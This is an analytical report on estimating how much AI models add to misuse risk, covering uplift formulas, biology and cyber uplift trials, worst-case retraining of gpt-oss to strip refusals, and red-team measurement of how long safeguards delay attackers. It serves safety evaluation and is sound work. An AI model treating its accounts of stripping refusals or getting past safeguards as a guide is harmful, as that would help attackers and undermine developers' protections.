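# Estimating how much AI helps misuse when there are no usage data

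## What misuse uplift is and why usage data are missing

Misuse uplift is the increase in harm, or in an attacker's chance of success, when the attacker has access to an AI model, compared with the same attacker working without it. Researchers call the attacker a threat actor, which could be a fraudster, a hacking group or someone trying to grow a pathogen. AI developers and government institutes estimate uplift mainly to decide whether to release a model and how strong its safeguards should be, so they usually want the estimate before anyone outside the company has used the model. At that stage they can test what the model can do, but they don't yet have data on who will misuse it or how often.

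Every estimate of uplift depends on a baseline, which is the harm or success rate expected without the model being assessed. Goldstein and Sastry (2024) describe a study that lacked one in *The PPOu Framework*, a scheme for judging how likely malicious use is. In a 2023 exercise, MIT students got a chatbot to suggest four possible pandemic pathogens and give instructions for building them. The preprint caught policymakers' attention, but the study did not check whether the students could have found as much with Google. Goldstein and Sastry write that later studies that did measure uplift gave a "messier picture".

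The baseline also changes, because an attacker in 2026 can use other companies' AI models as well as search engines. Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds beyond those tools. NIST, the US standards agency, limits its draft guideline *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) to marginal risk and tells assessors to count existing AI models among the attacker's alternatives. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, assesses each risk in two ways in its *Risk Report* (2026): as the "marginal" risk over and above other developers' systems, and as the "absolute" risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like its own. There is a good case for giving both. Suppose five companies offer equally capable models. Each can truthfully report a marginal risk close to zero, because an attacker turned away by one company can try the other four,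 but the five together may have raised the harm a great deal.

### From ability to harm

Uplift in ability is the difference a model makes to what a person can do. Uplift in risk is the extra harm that results, and it can be small even when the uplift in ability is large. NIST points out that harm to the public often follows from a chain of tasks, and that a model may help with only some of them; the attacker may still need equipment, materials and a way to reach victims. Even a model that helped with every task would cause no extra harm if nobody with bad intentions used it.

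A short formula keeps the two kinds of uplift apart:

U = D × [N × g × (p1 − p0) + M × p1]

U is the extra harm expected in a year. Without the model, attackers make N attempts a year, a fraction p0 of them succeed, and each success does damage D, so the yearly harm is D × N × p0. With the model, a share g of those same attempts get its full benefit and succeed at the higher rate p1, while the rest still succeed at p0. This raises the yearly harm by D × N × g × (p1 − p0), the first part of the formula. The share g, called the effective use share, falls below 1 when attackers cannot get the model, prefer another tool, or run into safeguards. Safeguards here means anything that hinders misuse, including refusal training, classifiers that block dangerous requests, account bans and user vetting.

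M stands for attempts by people who would not have tried without the model. The formula treats all of these attempts as using the model. It counts them at the full p1 because these people would have done no harm without the model.

In an invented case, attackers make 1,000 attempts a year (N) at a crime that costs $10 million each time it succeeds (D). Without the model, 1% of attempts succeed (p0), and with it, 3% do (p1). We assume for now that every attempt gets the model's full benefit (g = 1) and that the model draws in nobody new (M = 0). The baseline is 10 successes and $100 million in losses a year. With the model, there are 30 successes and $300 million in losses, so the uplift is $200 million a year.

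| Term | Meaning | Base case | Where evidence can come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| p0 | chance of success without the model | 1% | tests, past attacks |
| p1 | chance of success with the model | 3% | tests |
| N | attempts that would happen anyway | 1,000 a year | crime and incident records, intelligence |
| g | effective use share | 1 | usage data, with some help from tests of safeguards |
| M | extra attempts the model brings about | 0 | usage data, investigations |
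| D | damage per success | $10 million | records of past losses |

The harm a model adds depends on the difference between p1 and p0, although a tester might well report the tripled success rate in this example as a threefold uplift. If the two rates were 0.01% and 0.03%, the ratio would still be three, but the uplift would be $2 million. The choice of baseline matters just as much. If rival models already raise attackers' success rate to 2.5%, this model's marginal uplift drops to $50 million, even though the attackers who use it are as dangerous as before.

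When D is very large, even rare attempts and a small rise in their chance of success can produce substantial expected harm. For biological attacks, Anthropic uses COVID-19 as a guide to scale and cites an estimate of about $16 trillion for the harm to the United States alone. If an attack would do that much damage and there is one attempt a year, raising its chance of success by one in 100,000 adds $160 million a year in expected harm. That is not far from the figure in the base case, which assumes a thousand attempts. Anthropic can therefore hold both that attempts are rare and that the expected harm is substantial.

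The formula uses the same D with and without the model, so it understates the uplift if the model also makes each successful attack more damaging. It also treats all attackers as one group, whereas NIST notes that a criminal organisation and a nation state might use the same ability to find software vulnerabilities in different ways. Applying the formula separately to each kind of attacker and adding the results addresses this second problem.

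### What tests can inform, and what they cannot

Tests such as uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who do not on the same task, can inform estimates of p0 and p1 but do not measure them. Anthropic writes that strong scores are hard to translate into an estimate of how much a model would help someone carrying out a project over months. It does not know how skilled the threat actors are, and experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge (the practical know-how that turns theory into a working result) matters. Testers also have to use stand-in tasks because the real ones are too dangerous to run.

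N, g and M have to come from real-world data. Laboratory experiments can't show how many people want to commit a crime, or how many more would want to if it became easier. Researchers also can't simply run the experiment in the real world, because they would have to give the model to the people who might misuse it. Goldstein and Sastry give the example of the Internet Research Agency, a Russia-backed propaganda outfit. Goldstein and Sastry therefore distinguish how well a system performs a harmful task from "observed use", which covers who uses the system, what they do with it and how often.

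Their example of getting this wrong is from the 1980s, when US government analysts feared that the Soviets would break into American networks if the source code for encryption became public. That did not happen, but criminals did misuse encryption to hide their activity, including the trade in child sexual abuse material. In the formula's terms, the analysts had counted the wrong attackers and the wrong crime, and better tests of the encryption would not have corrected the mistake.

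### Default values and conservative ones

A default assumption is the value an assessor uses for a quantity until somebody measures it. A conservative assumption is one that, if wrong, overstates the risk. People often confuse the two, but the base case shows how they differ. Setting g = 1 is both a default and conservative, since the true share cannot be higher. Setting M = 0 is also a default, but if it is wrong, it understates the risk, because every newcomer whom the model leads to try adds 3% of $10 million, or $300,000, to the expected harm. A hundred of them would add $30 million, so the $200 million is not an upper bound.

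A cautious choice of p1 can also make the estimate conservative. Developers often test a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer nearly every request, so that the result reflects what an attacker could do if the model didn't refuse. For Claude Opus 5, Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several versions of the model, including a helpful-only one, and reported the highest score on each test. NIST also describes a "margin of safety", a buffer between the risk a developer estimates and the risk it expects in the world, which is wider when the harm is more serious or the estimate less certain. Because this margin is applied once, to the finished estimate, readers can see how large it is, whereas a conservative value for p1 or g is harder to spot within the calculation.

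Many release decisions are made without an estimate of U. They depend on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic calls this an "if-then" commitment. Its CB-1 threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use known kinds of chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Its CB-2 threshold concerns novel weapons, and a model crosses it if it can replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit.

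Both definitions describe ability and leave out the number of attackers and the share who use the model, so a developer can apply them without usage data, and can apply them conservatively. In July 2026 Anthropic wrote that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, but it gave Claude Opus 5 the matching protections, as it had with weaker models that it "conservatively treated" as having crossed the threshold. It later deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the same basis. This approach works well enough for choosing safeguards, but estimating how much harm to expect requires the whole formula.

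### Four situations without usage data

Usage data are records of how people use a deployed model, such as logs, safeguard flags, account bans, transcripts that staff have reviewed, and investigated incidents. A company that runs a model on its own servers can collect these records, and some companies publish a selection. For example, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) presents case studies from operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas of harm from cyber operations to biological misuse. Such records are the most direct evidence on g and M, but in four common situations nobody has them.

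The simplest reason usage data are missing is that the developer has not released the model. Every model starts out unreleased, and some stay that way. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes one that Anthropic had no current plans to offer outside the company. Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones because its most concrete task-based tests no longer registered gains in ability, so the tests could not compensate for the missing usage records. For an unreleased model, g = 1 is a forecast about conditions after release; until then, an outside attacker would have to steal the model or get help from an insider. NIST suggests borrowing evidence from "proxy models", similar systems already in use. This is sensible but has limits. Goldstein and Sastry warn that threat actors who ignored one generation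 of tools may take up the next, and a new model is most worrying where it differs from its predecessors.

A developer may instead publish the model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with suitable hardware can use to run the model privately. No prompt then passes through the developer's servers. The site that hosts the files can count downloads but not attempted crimes. Investigators have to rely on outside sources, which Goldstein and Sastry list as interviews with the people involved, criminal forums, leaked chat logs and purchase records. Attackers may also have a variant without the original guardrails, so often only access and choice keep g below 1. The gap in the data is also permanent. NIST notes that once weights have spread widely, the options for withdrawing the model or stopping further modification are severely limited.

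Usage data are also missing for customers whose contracts forbid the provider to keep their data, typically firms that handle trade secrets or medical records. A classifier can still screen each request as it passes, but the provider has no history to examine later. This matters most for slow, complicated harms. Anthropic expects that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need dozens of queries spread over weeks if not months, and a provider that deletes each exchange cannot review them together. Anthropic evidently sees room for improvement in its own rules, since by April 2026 it had completed an internal report on how new data retention policies could strengthen its safeguards. Its Claude Gov product, which runs on isolated networks for users with US Secret or Top Secret clearance, presents a similar difficulty. Isolation presumably puts that traffic beyond the company's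 ordinary monitoring, and Anthropic does not require the blocking classifiers there either. It relies on the government's vetting of the users, which is a reason to expect few attackers among them but does not show how many there are.

Finally, a provider may be free to record traffic but fail to do so, through a design choice or a mistake. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case in which a single setting turned off both blocking and logging. A company can also create a similar gap deliberately, by no longer examining conversations it has access to. Anthropic had planned to run slower, more thorough classifiers over past conversations, partly to learn how often users were getting around its safeguards. By February 2026 it had given that work a lower priority because the results had not been actionable enough. That may be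 a reasonable use of staff time, but it leaves one of the quantities that determine g unmeasured, though the company could have measured it.

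## Measuring uplift in tests before release

The most direct test of uplift in ability is an uplift trial, which is designed like a medical trial. Researchers randomly divide participants into two groups, give one group the AI model, and set both the same task, then grade and compare the results. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if the gap in results is too large to be chance, the model probably caused it. Researchers can use the results of the group without the model to estimate p0 for the test task, and those of the group with it to estimate p1.

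Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. (LLMs, or large language models, are the AI models behind chatbots such as Claude.) They advertised around Boston for adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the techniques involved, and enrolled 153 people, mostly undergraduates. Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

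Participants worked in four-hour sessions for eight weeks on five laboratory tasks that together imitate the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had an equipped laboratory and were told what each task should achieve, but they received no protocols and no teaching beyond safety training. One group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Firewalls blocked AI tools for the other group, although four of its members admitted to using them occasionally. Staff graded the samples without knowing which group had produced them. Participants inevitably knew whether they had a chatbot, which may have affected how they worked.

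### Where worst-case choices enter

Trial designers can copy the conditions a real attacker would face, or they can give the model every advantage to estimate the most it could help. The published trials mix the two approaches, so their results are hard to compare.

Safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss, a model whose weights OpenAI planned to publish. The version meant for release scored zero on a set of questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After further training that removed the refusals and made it better at biology, the model did better than human experts on the same questions. A tester who had looked only at the release version could have mistaken its refusals for a lack of ability. This is a reason to test helpful-only models, which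 are trained not to refuse, particularly when attackers will be able to retrain the model themselves.

Anthropic removed the safeguards for its own planning trial. Hong and colleagues used models without safety classifiers, which is a smaller change because the models can still refuse requests. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran a trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, in which half of the participants with AI met refusals. Their result therefore already includes some of the effect of safeguards, and an assessor who used it and also lowered g to allow for refusals would count that effect twice.

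Designers also decide how strongly to encourage participants to use the model. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a trial of biology tasks done on a computer, encouraged the model group to use it. Hong and colleagues left the choice to participants, some of whom hardly used the models in eight weeks, so their trial measured the effect of having access. Since g already accounts for people who choose not to use the model, a trial of access alone will tend to underestimate p1 if the model helps.

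The proxy task can bias the result in either direction. A written plan leaves out the equipment, materials and manual skill on which a real attempt might fail, so a good plan can overstate its author's ability. A proxy can also understate uplift by removing the part of the job where a model would be most useful. In one virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave every participant the published paper that the task was based on. The internet-only group scored 0.582 out of 1 and the model group 0.534. The researchers suspect that, with the paper in hand, participants only had to read it and no longer needed to search for information.

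### Anthropic's planning trial

In Anthropic's trial, participants had two days to draft a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group could use the internet but not Claude, while the others could use both. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), the groups had only eight to ten members, and Anthropic contracted them through two outside firms. Staff at the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

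The controls scored 25%. The group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, which is 2.53 times as high, and the group with the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% ± 11%, or 1.70 times as high. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2.8 as the threshold for its stricter safeguards, which would have required a score of 70%. Opus 4 fell short, but 70% is well inside the range of 63% ± 13%. In a group of ten, two people scoring 35 points higher would have raised the average to the threshold. Anthropic gave Opus 4 the stricter safeguards anyway, as a precaution.

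Every participant's plan contained critical failures. An earlier account of these trials, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), reports that people with the Claude 4 models made substantially fewer of them than the controls did, which is evidence of real help with planning. But the 63% is a score for a written plan and doesn't measure the chance of carrying it out. If one critical failure is enough to stop an attack, all of these plans might have failed, with or without Claude. The ratio of 2.53 therefore can't be used as an estimate of the ratio of p1 to p0.

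The same table lists Opus 4's result under the newer Claude Opus 4.6 because Anthropic did not repeat the trial. Anthropic reserves these expensive trials for models below the frontier, where it still has to decide whether lighter safeguards would be enough. This is a sensible way to choose safeguards, since another high score for a top model would not change the choice. But the models that could help an attacker most may therefore have no trial results of their own.

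### What happened in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues' main measure was whether participants completed the three core tasks in the sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%), so at face value the models didn't help.

However, the trial had only nine successes, so it could easily have missed a substantial effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with a model that greatly reduces the success rate and with one that more than doubles it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without the models and 40% with them. The experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. Because so few people succeeded with the internet alone, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of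 the odds.

The models look more useful on measures of partial progress. The share of participants who reached each step was higher in the model group for 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In the cell culture task, which involves keeping living cells healthy over several rounds of growth, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

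The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The model gives a 95% chance that the true value lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and a roughly 86% chance that AI helps at all. The researchers turned to this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less weight than a result they had committed to in advance. Still, 1.4 is a better default than assuming no uplift, and an assessor who wanted a conservative value could use 2.62.

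Even 2.62 would be a conservative figure only for mid-2025 models used by novices like these. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", because models and people's skill at using them are changing.

### Ratios and percentage points

Zhang and colleagues report a much more striking figure, that novices with AI models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with the internet alone across eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. This figure is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so going from a 50% to a 75% chance of success triples the odds. Accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, which is roughly 3.4 times as high and a gain of about 12 percentage points. Someone who reads only "4.16 times more accurate" is likely to miss that novices with AI models were still wrong more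 than 80% of the time.

| Trial | What the percentage measures | Internet only | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | rubric score for a plan | 25% | 63% | 38 points | 2.53 |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4 | rubric score for a plan | 25% | 42% | 17 points | 1.70 |
| Zhang and colleagues | accuracy on computer-based tasks | about 5% | just over 17% | about 12 points | about 3.4 |
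| Hong and colleagues, cell culture | people who succeeded | 55.3% | 68.8% | 13.5 points | 1.25 |
| Hong and colleagues, core sequence | people who succeeded | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |

In percentage points, the gain in Zhang and colleagues' trial is slightly smaller than the gain in cell culture, but its ratio is almost three times as large because the controls got so few answers right. As in the base case, the difference is a better guide to expected harm than the ratio, but only if the percentages are success rates at something close to the real task. The largest difference in the table, 38 points in Anthropic's trial, is in rubric scores rather than success rates.

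Another problem with defining a threshold as a ratio is that the result depends on how well the controls do. If Anthropic's controls had scored 50%, even perfect plans from the Claude group would have produced a ratio of only 2. Once the controls score above about 36%, no model can reach 2.8. Better search engines or more capable recruits in the control group could therefore make a model appear safer without changing what it can do for an attacker.

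These trials compare access to AI models with access to the internet alone, so their figures help estimate what AI in general adds, but they don't measure the marginal risk of releasing one more model. Measuring that risk would require a control group with access to the models already on the market.

### The cyber trial and its rerun

The UK AI Security Institute commissioned the trial by Aguirre and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, to find out how much AI helps non-expert attackers. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants of varying skill attempted three practice attacks from start to finish. Half had AI tools, including OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rest had none.

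The effects on completing a whole attack were mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Almost nobody finished the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest one, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among people with a technical background. Novices gained most on the opening questions, a gain Aguirre and colleagues call "onboarding" uplift. They think the AI gave novices some mixture of basic skill and the motivation to carry on. If AI has the same effect on would-be criminals, it would increase M, the number of extra attempts, as well as p1.

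RAND then gave the same challenges to newer AI systems, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code, a tool that lets a model run commands by itself. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 altogether. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and people stepped in only to deal with stalled processes.

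This rerun had no control group of its own, but the earlier trial comes close to providing one, since people without AI had almost always failed the harder attacks. On those attacks, the uplift rose from roughly zero to nearly the maximum possible. The rerun changed both the models and the way people used them, from chatbots that give advice to agents that do the work, so it can't show which change mattered more. It does show how quickly a careful trial can go out of date, since models already available to the public had overtaken the original results by the time RAND published them in late May 2026.

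Solving these challenges is still easier than attacking a well-run company. Sperisen and colleagues point out that the practice systems had no defenders who might notice an intruder and respond. They also note that AI helps defenders, which a test of attack alone doesn't measure. Their results justify a high p1 for attacks on neglected, unpatched systems, but are much weaker evidence about attacks on well-defended ones.

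### OpenAI's worst-case test

Wallace and colleagues took the role of a skilled attacker instead of recruiting ordinary people. They assumed this attacker had a computing budget in the millions of dollars and could retrain gpt-oss for harmful purposes, but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then retrained gpt-oss and measured how capable it became in biology and cybersecurity.

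OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, which it had judged to be below the "High" level in its risk policy. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and trailed it on the others. In external tests by the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, the two were about equal, and gpt-oss was 3 to 5 points ahead of a leading open-weight rival, DeepSeek R1. In cybersecurity, the retrained model scored below o3. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss.

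The assumed attacker is a conservative choice. The comparison is also partly conservative, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the rival open models in the same way, which probably makes gpt-oss look further ahead of them than it is. But the "worst case" is only the worst that one team produced with the methods of 2025. They acknowledge that their training data were limited and their software tools fairly simple, so a better-equipped team might have got more out of the model.

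This design is better suited to measuring marginal risk than a trial that compares a model with internet access, because it compares models with each other. But, as Wallace and colleagues recognise, a series of open releases, each only slightly ahead of the last, could eventually reach a dangerous level without any single release appearing to matter. Because no people took part, the scores also give no direct estimate of p1 − p0. They support a judgement that one model is no more dangerous than another, and that judgement is useful only if somebody has assessed the other model well.

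### Errors in both directions

In some ways, these designs overstate what attackers could do. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and materials, and let people work on the tasks separately. A real attacker would have to obtain the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks into one project, probably in secret. Planning trials leave out even more of what an attacker would have to do. Each extra obstacle lowers the chance of success both with and without AI, and also shrinks the gap between the two unless the model helps with that obstacle too.

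Other features of these tests lead them to understate uplift, and one of the most important is participants' poor use of the model. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often outperformed the novices they were supposed to help. On a test of molecular biology, for example, the models scored 0.492 and the assisted novices 0.253, so participants could have nearly doubled their score by copying the right model's answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image for it to examine, although part of the work was judging by eye. But heavier users did no better at cell culture than light users, so using the models more might not have helped. Participants may instead have lacked skill at asking questions, or enough knowledge of biology to recognise a bad answer.

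Short trials can also miss help that only makes a difference over time. Two days is much shorter than the months that Anthropic thinks a weapons project would take. Even the eight-week trial restricted participants to their sessions and barred them from studying the subject at home, limits that a determined attacker would not face. Some participants who reached the later steps might have finished with more time.

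The age of the model makes a large difference too. RAND and OpenAI both ran planning or information-gathering trials with 2023 models, and both found at most a mild effect. Walsh (2024) suggested that even this might overstate the results, since the OpenAI experiment tested whether people could find information, not whether they could use it to make anything. His criticism of the task was sound, but the models changed faster than the tasks did. In 2025 Anthropic contrasted its own results with a similarly designed 2023 experiment, which had found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without AI.

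Researchers can't easily keep up with new models by running trials more often. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which describes a pilot with staff at Los Alamos National Laboratory, notes that such studies are hard to do well and can take months to plan and run. For cyberattacks, testers can rerun the challenges with a new agent in an afternoon. People still have to do laboratory work by hand, so the biological evidence will keep lagging further behind the models.

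The published trials probably overstate how much the models they tested would have helped a real attack. Older trials are more likely to understate how much current models would help, and in cybersecurity they clearly do. An assessor who uses an old trial as a conservative value for p1 needs to allow separately for AI progress since the trial.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

How reassuring the laboratory results are depends partly on the role of tacit knowledge, which people find hard to put into words. If making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge that takes years to acquire, a chatbot that can recite a protocol may add little to an attacker's chances. In the RAND paper *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that this idea has made safety assessments falsely reassuring.

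Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, the Norwegian ultranationalist who built a bomb in 2011 with no real scientific training. He learned from online sources and solved problems as they came up. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a commentary on their paper, reports their claim that his work was more complex than the laboratory manipulations used with animal viruses. They propose breaking know-how into separate elements that a model can explain. They then conversed with three models from 2024, including ChatGPT-4o, and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for producing a known virus. They conclude that AI could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons.

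Breivik's case weakens the assumption that only trained people can do difficult technical work. It is less useful as evidence of uplift from AI, because he had no AI model. If anything, it is a reason to set p0 higher. It is also a single case, chosen because it succeeded, so it can't show how many others tried something similar and gave up. The conversations are more relevant, but they show what a model can write, and the disagreement is over what a novice could do with that text.

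Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, thinks written instructions would not be enough to make a biological weapon. She describes a Soviet anthrax weapon that scientists designed at an institute in Russia and sent to a plant in Kazakhstan for production. The plant had extensive protocols and samples, yet it took five years to produce the weapon, and its staff closed the gaps in their knowledge only when the designers came to work alongside them. In her view, some knowledge belongs to a team or an organisation, and no individual could write it down. Novices also can't tell when a model's instructions are wrong. She adds that producing a pathogen is only one stage in making a weapon, and each later stage needs its own skills.

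Her example also has limits. A state programme producing a weapon on an industrial scale had to solve problems that a small group might avoid, and the plant's staff had no AI model to consult when a step failed. But the example does show that even professionals can need far more than a detailed protocol.

The trials offer some evidence on individual skills. Cell culture depends on sterile technique and on judging the health of cells by eye, which people usually learn from a mentor. Hong and colleagues expected novices to find it hard, but more than half of those with only the internet succeeded. In a much smaller Anthropic pilot in 2024, with eight people and basic protocols, participants also did surprisingly well in the laboratory whether or not they had Claude. These results support Brent and McKelvey's view that tacit knowledge is a weaker barrier than many assessors assume. They give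 less support to the idea that AI removes the barrier, since participants in both groups of the larger trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

Few participants completed the molecular cloning task, which involves assembling pieces of DNA, and the models often supplied incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. These are errors in explicit knowledge. As Ouagrham-Gormley would expect, novices were poorly equipped to catch them, but a more accurate model would make fewer of them. Part of the low success rate in 2025 may therefore have come from faults that developers can correct, rather than from a lasting shortage of tacit knowledge.

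None of these trials tested the shared knowledge of a team, or the later stages of making a weapon, where Ouagrham-Gormley's case is strongest. The evidence no longer justifies a very low p1 for a single laboratory skill on the grounds that novices lack know-how. That lack of know-how remains a plausible reason for a low p1 for a complete weapons project, but only history and expert judgement support it.

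## Estimating how much safeguards reduce uplift

After estimating p1, often with a helpful-only model, a developer still needs to know how much of that uplift attackers would get from the released version. Safeguards lower the effective use share, g, but testing them doesn't produce a value for g. For example, skilled testers might need two days to get one forbidden answer, but the developer still wouldn't know how many real attackers would give up sooner.

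*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) connects safeguards to uplift by treating them as extra time that a misuser must spend. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk from a system stays below a stated level. The paper's example concerns an imaginary developer whose AI assistant could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and an attempt counts only if it lasts more than two weeks. The developer sets a limit on expected harm and releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below it. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which helped to write the example safety case, presents this method as one of several.

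### Measuring the delay

Experts first write a set of requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. A red team, whose job is to get past the safeguards, then tries to get the answers from the protected model. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the unprotected model's. The developer records how long each tester takes to get each answer, and uses these times to estimate how long an attacker would need for any given number of requests.

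Constant account bans would interrupt the testers' work, so the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when they would have been banned, and adds the delay a ban would have caused to their recorded time. A second team estimates that delay, and experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods that the team can't try.

The testers have several advantages over a real attacker. The developer hires them for their skill at getting past safeguards, lets them start with the easiest requests, and tells them the score of every answer they submit. A novice would need particular answers at particular stages and, as the biology trials suggest, might not recognise a wrong one. These advantages shorten the measured delay, so the estimate of risk is conservative. Unmotivated testers would have the opposite effect, so Clymer and colleagues want the developer to pay bonuses for success and to hire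 people who own no shares in the company.

### From delay to risk

The uplift model compares the expected yearly harm with the protected assistant to the harm with no assistant:

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

U = R_post − R_none

Here a is the expected number of attempts a year, D is the damage per success, and f(t) is the distribution of the time t that attackers are willing to spend. An attacker who spends time t succeeds with probability p_none(t) without an assistant and p_post(t) with a safeguarded one. The integral averages these probabilities over all attackers, so the risk is the number of attempts times the damage per success times the average chance of success.

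The paper's formula for R_none contains p_pre(t), the chance of success with the unprotected assistant. This must be a misprint, because R_none is defined as the risk with no assistant. The printed formula would give zero or negative uplift for any model whose safeguards slow attackers down.

A further equation brings in the red team's results:

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker with the unprotected assistant makes Q requests a week, so r requests take r/Q weeks. Getting those requests past the safeguards takes an extra E(r) weeks. For example, if an attacker would have a 3% chance of success after ten weeks with the unprotected assistant, and the safeguards add ten weeks, the attacker needs twenty weeks to reach 3%. On a graph of the chance of success against time, the safeguards move each point on the curve to the right, and an attacker who won't work the extra weeks has a lower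 chance of success.

Clymer and colleagues would ask threat experts to estimate a, D, f(t) and p_none(t), and to use tests of dangerous capabilities to estimate p_pre(t) and Q. The red team would provide only E(r).

These quantities correspond closely to those in the formula for U at the start. The number of attempts, a, corresponds to N, and the averages of p_none(t) and p_pre(t) correspond to p0 and p1. The model leaves out M, the extra attempts the assistant causes. It gives a value for g, the uplift with safeguards divided by the uplift without them.

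### An example with three groups of attackers

To fit the base case to this model, suppose its 1,000 attempts come from three groups of attackers, who will spend 4, 12 and 40 weeks respectively. Each week of work adds 0.1 percentage points to an attacker's chance of success without the AI model, and 0.3 with the unprotected AI model. Getting past the safeguards takes ten weeks, after which they cause no delay. Each success does $10 million of damage, as before. All of these figures are invented.

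| Time each attacker will spend | Attempts a year | Chance of success, no model | Chance, model without safeguards | Chance, model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 600 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.4% |
| 12 weeks | 300 | 1.2% | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| 40 weeks | 100 | 4% | 12% | 9% |
| Expected successes | 1,000 | 10 | 30 | 15 |
| Expected harm | | $100 million | $300 million | $150 million |

The four-week attackers would run out of time before the model gave them any help. The twelve-week attackers would have two weeks left to use it, which is worth only 0.6%, so they do better without it. The forty-week attackers get thirty weeks of use and more than double their chance of success. The safeguards therefore cut the uplift from $200 million to $50 million, so g is 0.25. Only one attempt in ten benefits from the model, but those are the attempts it helps most.

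The table assumes that attackers ignore the model when it would hinder them more than it helped. The published equations don't include this rule. Applied literally, they give the four-week group no chance and the twelve-week group a 0.6% chance, and the uplift falls to $8 million. Some attackers may well waste time on the model, but a conservative estimate shouldn't depend on this.

The average delay is also not enough to estimate uplift. Suppose half of the attackers in each group got past the safeguards at once and the other half needed twenty weeks. The average would still be ten weeks, but the uplift would be $110 million instead of $50 million, because many more impatient attackers would get the model's help. Clymer and colleagues allow for this by treating E(r) as a range of possible delays, each with its own probability.

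The least certain input may be f(t), because a red team can't measure how patient real attackers are. All the remaining uplift in the table comes from the forty-week group, so if there were 200 such attackers instead of 100, that uplift would double to $100 million. The model replaces a guess about g with a measured delay and a guess about patience. This is still an improvement, since investigators can at least find out how long people in past plots kept trying.

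### The six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say some are false, without saying which, and that all can be made conservative. One is reasonable for some threats, and the other five are false if taken literally, though they don't all bias the estimate in the same direction.

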